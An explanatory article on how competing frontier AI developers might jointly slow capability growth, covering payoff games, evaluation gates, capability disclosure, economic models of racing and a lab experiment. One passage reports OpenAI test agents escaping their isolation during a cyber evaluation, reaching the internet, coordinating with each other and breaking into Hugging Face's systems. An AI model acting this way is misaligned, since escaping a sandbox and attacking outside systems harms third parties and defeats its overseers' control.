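# Coordinated restraint among frontier AI developers: evaluation gates and capability disclosure

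## What coordinated restraint is, and why developers say they cannot slow down alone

Coordinated restraint in AI development is an arrangement in which competing companies jointly limit how fast they make their models more capable. It concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The aim is to allow more time for safety work, which covers research on the models as well as their security and outside oversight.

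*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses two quantities to argue for restraint in developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The capability frontier is the level of capability a developer has reached, and the safety range is the highest level it can develop or deploy safely. General AI research raises the frontier, and safety research raises the range. The developer can continue while the range is above the frontier, but it must hold capability back when its risk evaluations indicate that the frontier has passed the range or soon will. The paper adds that faster development slows the growth of the range, because safety researchers use current models in their work. If development runs twice as fast, they have half as long with each level of model before a stronger one replaces it, so they have made less progress by the time they reach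 each later level.

Racing means developing AI at full speed regardless of the state of safety work, whereas pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work, which may sometimes require a pause.

### The fear of slowing alone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The obstacle, according to the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that each firm may expect a rival to press on as soon as the firm itself slows down.

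The table below reduces the problem to two developers, A and B. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for the developer, counting both its profits and its exposure to a disaster.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both do better by pacing together than by racing together. If A paces alone, it loses customers and its place at the front, and a large enough disaster caused by B's model would still hurt both companies. If A is sure that B will pace, A should pace too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If A is sure that B will race, A should race, because it gets 1 instead of 0. If A is unsure and gives probability p to B pacing, then pacing is worth 3p to A on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should pace only if p is above one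 half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which neither side gains by racing while the other paces, but both may race out of mistrust.

If each 2 is replaced with a 4, the problem is harder to solve. A developer that races while its rival holds back now does better than it would under shared restraint, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the parties meet only once, trust is not enough to prevent racing. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing.

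It is unclear which of these games the developers are in, and Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* has passages that fit both. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, as a company in an assurance game would. It also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a company that carries on while the others pause could take the lead. Secrecy may explain the difference. A rival can respond to open racing by racing too, but it cannot respond to development it does not see, so a company that hides its development can raise its payoff from 2 to 4.

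How bad the bottom-right cell is depends heavily on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing labs and compares racing with a common rule, a limit that binds every competing developer at once. In its baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 75% under racing and 5.8% under the common rule. The 75% is an input taken from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If the input is 25% instead, the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%, and the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Coordination still helps a great deal in the milder case, but anyone who thinks racing poses little danger will see much less reason to give up speed for it.

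When developers say they "cannot" slow down alone, they mean that doing so would hurt their business and, by their own reckoning, achieve little. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. Competition, the prospect of record stock-market listings and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China all discourage them from doing so. Anthropic concedes that one lab could pause immediately, but argues that a lone pause would change which lab leads and do little else. The companies have a stake in this argument. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

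### Two mechanisms: gates and disclosure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as a serious cyberattack. An evaluation gate is a rule that stops training, internal use or release when a model crosses a set threshold on these tests, until the developer meets stated conditions. Under capability disclosure, a developer tells rivals, evaluators, governments or the public what its models can do, including models it has not released.

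A developer might be most of the way through training a new model when a scheduled test shows that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

Under a gate, a developer fixes in advance the test result at which it must stop. When a model reaches that result, training halts, the planned release date is dropped, and staff who were about to use the model lose access to it, apart from those working on its safety. The halt ends only when the developer can show what the rule requires, which might be that outside testers have tried and failed to get the model to attack a network, and that thieves could not easily copy it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of this kind, called checkpoints, in Amodei's proposals. Once a model's abilities reached a set level, its developer would have to show that it was safe in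 specified respects before developing it further or putting it into use.

Under disclosure alone, the developer can keep training but has to report the test result within an agreed time. Any effect depends on how the recipients respond. A rival may test its own model for the same ability, and a government agency may warn the operators of vulnerable networks or decide to step in. But a rival may also conclude that it has fallen behind and speed up.

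In the payoff table, a gate that binds both developers removes the option of racing once a model becomes dangerous. Disclosure leaves that option open but affects p, each developer's confidence in the other. The two mechanisms can also depend on each other, since B cannot know that A's gate has closed unless someone tells B.

### What a rule can restrain

A rule for "slowing AI" can apply to any of four activities, though developers and lawmakers often talk as if there were only one. The imagined model shows how much the four differ.

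- Training. The developer stops or delays the computation that makes the model more capable. The break-in ability grows no further, but the copies already made keep the ability they have.
- Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before, or without, public release. A limit here protects against accidents and against misuse by insiders, and it applies even if the public never hears of the model.
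- Public release. Holding the model back keeps it from criminals who would have used the product. It does nothing about a model that the company runs on its own computers.
- The use of AI to do AI research. Staff might still use the model to mend software, but not to design or train its successor.

A rule that restricts one activity leaves developers free to continue others. A company that delays releasing a model while using it to develop the next one may even extend its lead. Fudenberg and Koh analyse a version of this problem in which rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds, and makes pacing harder to sustain. In their basic model, danger depends on how far the most capable AI model exceeds the level that safety work can handle, so a pause in training removes the danger only once safety work has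 caught up.

Recent proposals distinguish between training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law on frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. On 30 November 2026, the day the essay appeared, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and announced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It did so without waiting for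 its rivals, so a developer can slow down alone, at least by weeks.

### What changed in 2026

Concern about a race among AI companies predates 2026, but it became more pressing that year because of evidence that AI systems were taking over parts of AI research. Anthropic published the fullest account of this on 4 June. By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

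Judgement was harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. The best model of April 2026 improved on the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. All these figures are Anthropic's own, and another Claude model graded the judgement test. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts about the larger claim that models may soon build their own successors.

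Even partial automation of AI development changes the payoff table by increasing what a developer loses if it slows down alone. If today's best model helps build the next one, a developer that pauses for two months loses those months and also the help that a better model would have given it afterwards. The same tools can also speed up safety research, which shifts the payoffs in the other direction. Anthropic reports a safety experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

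Anthropic used this evidence to propose that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. For such a pause to mean much, several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the treaties that might serve as models took decades to build. It promised research and meetings on the systems a pause would still need, but said only that it "expects" it would join a verified slowdown. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* observed that none of the necessary systems existed, and that a lab that asks the industry to agree on when to stop also keeps building until the industry agrees.

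About five weeks later, in July 2026, AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation that required them to find and exploit flaws in software. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks got around the controls that isolated them, reached the internet, shared what they found with one another, and attacked outside systems in search of solutions. They were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

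A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release drove most of this, so a gate on public release would not have applied to it. OpenAI had also left off many of its product safeguards, partly to see what the models could do. Dangerous-capability tests are therefore a source of danger themselves, and a gate that relies on them needs secure places to run them. The episode also poses a problem for disclosure, because for nine days OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing at Hugging Face and so could not have told anyone. It had had earlier chances to find out how its agents were behaving. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company had failed to act on several such signs.

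On 28 July, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked only that the US government back an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,100 people signed on the first day, according to the Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and more than 1,300 had signed by September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

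The statement asks for a way to slow AI development without asking anyone to slow down now, and its signers differ on the rest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing the tools before the government does. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply.

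### The questions a designer has to answer

Anthropic noted that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Someone designing a full arrangement has a few more questions to answer, and the order matters because each answer narrows the later choices.

1. Will the parties want to comply? If each would pace given confidence in the others, the arrangement mainly has to supply that confidence. If each would rather race while the others pace, it has to make racing cost more.
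2. What triggers restraint? The rule must name the test, the result that counts, the activities that then stop and the evidence that lets them start again.
3. What do developers reveal, to whom and how soon? A report to a government office carries different risks from a report to a rival.
4. Who checks? The Hugging Face incident shows that a developer's word is not enough even when it is honest, since the developer may not know what its own models have done.
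5. What follows a breach? The other parties might simply resume racing, or a regulator might impose a penalty. Either threat has to outweigh what a developer could gain before anyone found it out.

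## When competing developers slow down without being forced

An agreement to slow down needs little enforcement if the developers would keep to it anyway. The agreement's designer can test this by checking whether each developer would earn more if everyone slowed down than if everyone raced, and whether it would slow down even if it expected its rivals to keep racing.

### Pacing along a rising safety threshold

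Fudenberg and Koh address both questions with a mathematical model. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Racing for one unit of time adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, the highest capability that safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. Firms that pace along the threshold raise their capability at speed g. There is no risk of catastrophe while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which can grow as that firm moves further above it. A catastrophe would permanently end both firms' profits.

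Until then, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a lower rate β. If α is 2 and β is 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profits by about 7.4, and one more unit for its rival cuts them by about 63%. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same pace.

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 1 − g units of capability per unit of time, and its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Racing also exposes both firms to the hazard, which may rise as the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value to a firm as the actual hazard does. When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth outweighs the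 danger, and each firm prefers a race to joint pacing.

The other cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts this firm equally whether or not it slows down, so by slowing down it gives up all the growth its own extra capability would bring, (1 − g)α. A leading firm gains by slowing down alone only when the effective hazard is above this higher cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

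In the paper's worked example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and firms discount future profits at a rate r of 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. The leader starts at the safety threshold with its rival 0.1 units behind. The table shows the leader's expected profits, discounted and weighted by the chance of survival, as a multiple of its current profit rate.

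| Effective hazard | Both race | Leader slows, rival never does | Leader slows, rival joins in once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.379 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

Fudenberg and Koh report that, at a hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 0.3448 to the leader and slowing alone is worth 0.3396. The other figures here follow from their formulas. Slowing alone is worse because the added safety is so brief. The leader drops to half speed, and its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. That period is worth 0.150 to the leader. The two then race with the lead gone, which is worth only another 0.189. If the rival had also slowed down once it caught up, the second part would have been worth 0.220, and slowing down would have been the better choice.

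In the bottom row, the hazard is high enough that the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In the top row, where the hazard is 0.4, both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together, so neither would ask for an agreement. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer to escape the race. The public might still want an agreement, because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. If a liability law made them bear some of the harm to everyone else, they would race in fewer cases.

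In these formulas, raising β, the damage that each firm's progress does to the other, lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. Firms that hurt each other more gain less from racing together, so joint pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger. Contrary to a common intuition, fiercer rivalry therefore makes restraint possible in more cases, though restraint in those added cases depends on trust.

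Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that pace can now move almost as fast as firms that race. Even if safety work keeps up almost perfectly, mistrustful firms still race over some range of dangers when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap above the threshold.

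In the middle range, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other starts racing. The threat works only if each firm can detect that the other has started, and slow detection weakens it. The leader may also prefer to keep racing if the firms are already far above the safety threshold, because a pause would mean giving up growth and remaining in danger for a long time while safety work catches up. An agreement that would have held early in a race can therefore fail if the firms reach it late.

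### What a month of delay is worth

Fudenberg and Koh chose their numbers for illustration, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, attaches months and probabilities to a similar problem. In its model, each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research during a takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower lab spends longer with dangerous models, but it has learnt more about safety by the time it builds each stronger one. If the learning outweighs the longer exposure, each month of delay lowers the total hazard.

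If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and they would not choose it, whether they were racing or agreeing on a common rule. The case for slowing down therefore depends on safety research making progress during the delay.

A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard, and the paper calls the required amount the lab's hurdle. In the baseline, a month's delay reduces the value of a lab's future by 0.25% through discounting and by another 2.5% through lower odds of winning the commercial prize that goes to the market leader, for a total of 2.75%. But a lab that delays alone removes only the danger from its own models, which is one third of the industry's total. The month is therefore worthwhile only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

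For N labs the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 8.3% has three parts:

- 0.25% is plain discounting, which would remain if one owner ran all the labs.
- 0.50% arises because each lab disregards the danger that its models pose to its rivals.
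- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

A common rule delays every lab equally, so no lab's odds of winning change and the danger decreases at all of them at once. The delay only has to clear the 0.25% hurdle, which is why a common rule allows much more of it.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
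| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule that reduces the risk to 6% nearly halts capability research. The takeoff finishes within six years only because computing power doubles every six months in the model. Political leaders are more likely to accept something like the last row, and a year's delay achieves about 40% of the full reduction in risk.

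Labs race faster when there are more of them, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller share of the danger. The hurdle is 5.0% for two labs and 10.6% for four. These figures apply if the industry's total danger, at a given level of research, stays the same however many labs share it. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case the paper calculates, from one lab to five.

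The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that the contest explains depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize for speed first closes over 90% of the gap. If each lab instead first has to count all the danger that its own research adds, risk falls from 75% to 33% with the contest still in place, so the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%. When the probability of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%. In that case, making labs answer for the danger they create would do somewhat more good than weakening the rewards for being first.

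### One lab's restraint

The same model gives an estimate of what a single lab achieves by slowing down while its two rivals choose their own best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all three do the same | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
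| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves a little over a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. This is still a large reduction in the probability of catastrophe, from 75% to 57%, and it does not support Anthropic's argument that a lone pause does little beyond changing which lab leads. The rivals also slow down, from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up to fill the gap, because a lab that has almost stopped is no longer much competition for the prize.

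When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep without winning it. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and the baseline sets it at exactly three times. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would speed up instead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slowdown can last without enforcement. The results differ because labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it, so none can respond when a rival breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Real developers can also change speed, but they see much less of each other's work, so Fudenberg and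 Koh's result applies only to the extent that developers can detect breaches.

The papers also differ on what better safety research would do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets pacing firms move faster, which makes racing less tempting. In Gan's model, racing labs use part of the extra safety to go faster. If they learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the risk at their old speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Safety research helps in both models, but funding it does not replace a limit on speed.

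### Where the calibration comes from and where it breaks

None of Gan's inputs was measured at a real lab. The 75%, the 18 months and the number of labs come from the AI Futures Project, as does a target of 40% for the risk under government safety reviews, which Gan uses to set how fast safety research reduces risk. Gan simply assumes the other inputs, including a discount rate of 3% a year and a prize worth half of what the industry stands to earn.

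Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then solved for the strength of the contest, κ, that makes this their best choice, so κ is not an observation either. Discounting and disregard for rivals account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, so the contest had to account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be if labs race that fast and the danger is that high, but it is not evidence for either condition.

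No contest strength makes it best for a lab to spend half its computing power on research if the takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at that speed is below about 11.8%. Labs still race in these cases. With κ kept at 0.075, a 9-month or 12-month takeoff drives research to its limit of 95% of computing power. When the danger is low, discounting and disregard for rivals are enough to push labs past the assumed 50%, even without a contest.

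The lower limit on risk matters because many experts would put the risk below it. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the figure for this model should be higher because the model concerns a takeoff at full speed and the surveys do not. For a reader who still believes the figure is near 5%, the calibrated results are of little use, and on Fudenberg and Koh's account the industry may well prefer to race.

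### An experiment with paying participants

Both papers assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a small race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, and players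 who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The rewards made restraint difficult. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would have collected 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could have expected about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival would have won the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 units. Each player therefore had a strong reason to be slightly less safe than the other, and if both acted on it, they could easily end up with about 7 units each.

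Neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting data came true. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at the 90% maximum and 55.8% at the 60% maximum. The rate was 64.0% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. They also expected each person's general taste for risk to help explain their choices, but a separate test of appetite for gambling did not predict who would play Unsafe.

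The findings about rivalry come from later, exploratory analysis. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round were about 80% to 140% higher, depending on the statistical model. In the preregistered mixed-effects model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the increase was only about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore be due to certain pairs being riskier throughout.

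The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in only one statistical model, and only when both players had chosen Safe the round before. That result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the model leaves out each player's first-round choice. In simpler models, players who were behind chose Unsafe slightly less often.

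The experiment also leaves out the shared harm that the economic models depend on. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness and could not protect both sides by slowing down. The best-supported finding is that raising the stakes from 60% to 90% did not make people more careful while the prize for being slightly ahead stayed the same, so a designer should not count on alarming test results alone to slow a race.

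### Rivals outside the agreement

Neither economic model includes a developer that never joins the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's setting, the danger comes from the most capable AI system, whoever owns it, so restraint among signatories lowers it only until a non-signatory reaches their level.

The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is one measure of how long that would take. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The lag is longer for the ability to attack computer systems, one of the abilities a gate would test. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the leading open model.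 The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

If all the closed developers stopped today and the open ones kept up their pace, the open models would catch up in about four months. If the closed developers continued at half speed, it would take about eight. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days fits within that margin, but the common rule in Gan's model, which adds 51 months to the takeoff, far exceeds it. A long slowdown therefore has to include the open-weight developers or be combined with some other way of restraining them.

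These figures are rough. They compare models available outside the companies, and the leading developers have stronger ones in-house, so the true gap is probably larger. Open developers might also progress more slowly without new closed models to learn from. But a closed developer that refused to sign could be much closer to the frontier than any open model. Users can also strip the safeguards from open models, as Semafor notes, and a developer cannot recall a model that others have already copied.

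### Unequal firms and uncertain danger

Fudenberg and Koh's two firms know the hazard and agree on it, but real developers do not. Suppose one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. In the table for the worked example, the worried firm would pace if its rival did, but the confident firm expects 0.417 from racing and 0.370 from pacing. The confident firm therefore races, and the worried firm's best response is to race as well. Because the less worried developer can cause both to race, an agreement needs evidence of danger that convinces the most sceptical party. This is a reason to have developers settle in advance which tests they will all accept.

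*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint about two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In it, doubt about who would win favours a pause. When neither state can be sure that superintelligence is within reach, racing is less attractive and pausing is rational across a wider range of risk levels. A developer that is confident of winning and unworried about the risk is the hardest to bring into an agreement.

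The preprint also lets one state be stronger than the other. Three of its four outcomes resemble Fudenberg and Koh's: both race, both pause, or either can happen depending on trust. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake. The model is simple. States can only race fully or pause fully, and the researchers inferred the 15% risk from racing from expert surveys. But it describes a way for an agreement to fail that would not arise between two equal firms.

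In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms have the same profit formula, but one can start ahead. The pacing strategy lets the laggard catch up by racing until it is level, which adds no danger while its models are weaker than the leader's. The leader has to be willing to give up its lead. In the worked example it is, because the lead is only 0.1 units. By the paper's formulas, a leader more than about 0.29 units ahead earns more by racing than by waiting for its rival. A common rule could let the leader stay in front by holding both firms to the same speed, but the laggard would then have to hold back models that are still safe.

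## Whether knowing a rival's capabilities calms a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, each firm always knows how capable the other's AI is. Real developers keep their unreleased models secret, and a disclosure rule would make them reveal more. Researchers who model technology races disagree about the effect of disclosure. Some find that rivals take more risks when they know each other's strength, while others find that an agreement to hold back depends on their knowing it.

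### Why openness can make a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued that competing AI teams become less safe as they learn more about one another. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

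A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle on safety levels that none would gain by changing on its own. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its capability lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this rule to two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a leader whose capability is 1.

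| | Narrow lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's capability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Leader's safety (lead ÷ enmity) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Safety at which the laggard would draw level | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Laggard's payoff from winning at that safety | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Laggard's payoff from losing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |

In both columns, the laggard's payoff is the same whether it loses or cuts its precautions enough to win. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would gain by cutting its precautions and winning. A leader with a rival close behind can therefore take few precautions without risking its lead.

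If each team instead knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.67 by Armstrong and colleagues' formula, however capable its rival is. The chance of disaster is then 33% in both columns. Making capabilities public raises that chance to 80% if the rival is close and lowers it to 20% if the rival is far behind, so the average effect depends on how often teams are closely matched. The next table gives the average risk for two teams, calculated from the same paper's formulas.

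| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a weak team can't tell that it is weak and needs to take large risks. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, any two closely matched teams take large risks, even if both are strong. As μ rises, capabilities spread out and two weak teams meet much less often, so private knowledge is safer than public knowledge. Public knowledge is safer when enmity and μ are both low.

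Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share what they know in that last situation and keep it secret when enmity or μ is higher. They add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could describe AI teams as effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That description no longer fits frontier developers, who release competing models and test them on the same public benchmarks. A disclosure rule can only move them from partly private knowledge towards public knowledge, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that change can either calm the race or intensify it.

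### When luck helps decide the winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states. A state's odds of winning depend on its lead in performance (capability minus safety) and on the race's decisiveness, m. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

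Making capabilities public has two opposing effects in this model. It reduces competition between states that find they are far apart in capability, but it leads states that find they are close to cut their precautions to get ahead. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6, and private knowledge is safer above that.

Luck changes the result because it reduces what a state gains by skipping precautions. If capabilities are public and luck matters a lot, two evenly matched states see that cutting corners would barely improve their odds, so both become more careful. If capabilities are private, a state that knows it is weak keeps cutting corners against a rival that is probably stronger. As m falls and luck matters more, risk therefore falls more slowly than it does when capabilities are public.

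Making capabilities public can also do little harm in a decisive race. In the same example, when luck plays no part, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. Secrecy makes a large difference only when capabilities vary more widely, as in the bottom row of the table above.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War history. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Also in October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. This public demonstration by a close rival also set off a race. President Eisenhower had given speed a low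 priority in the American satellite programme, but the United States launched its first satellite within four months of Sputnik.

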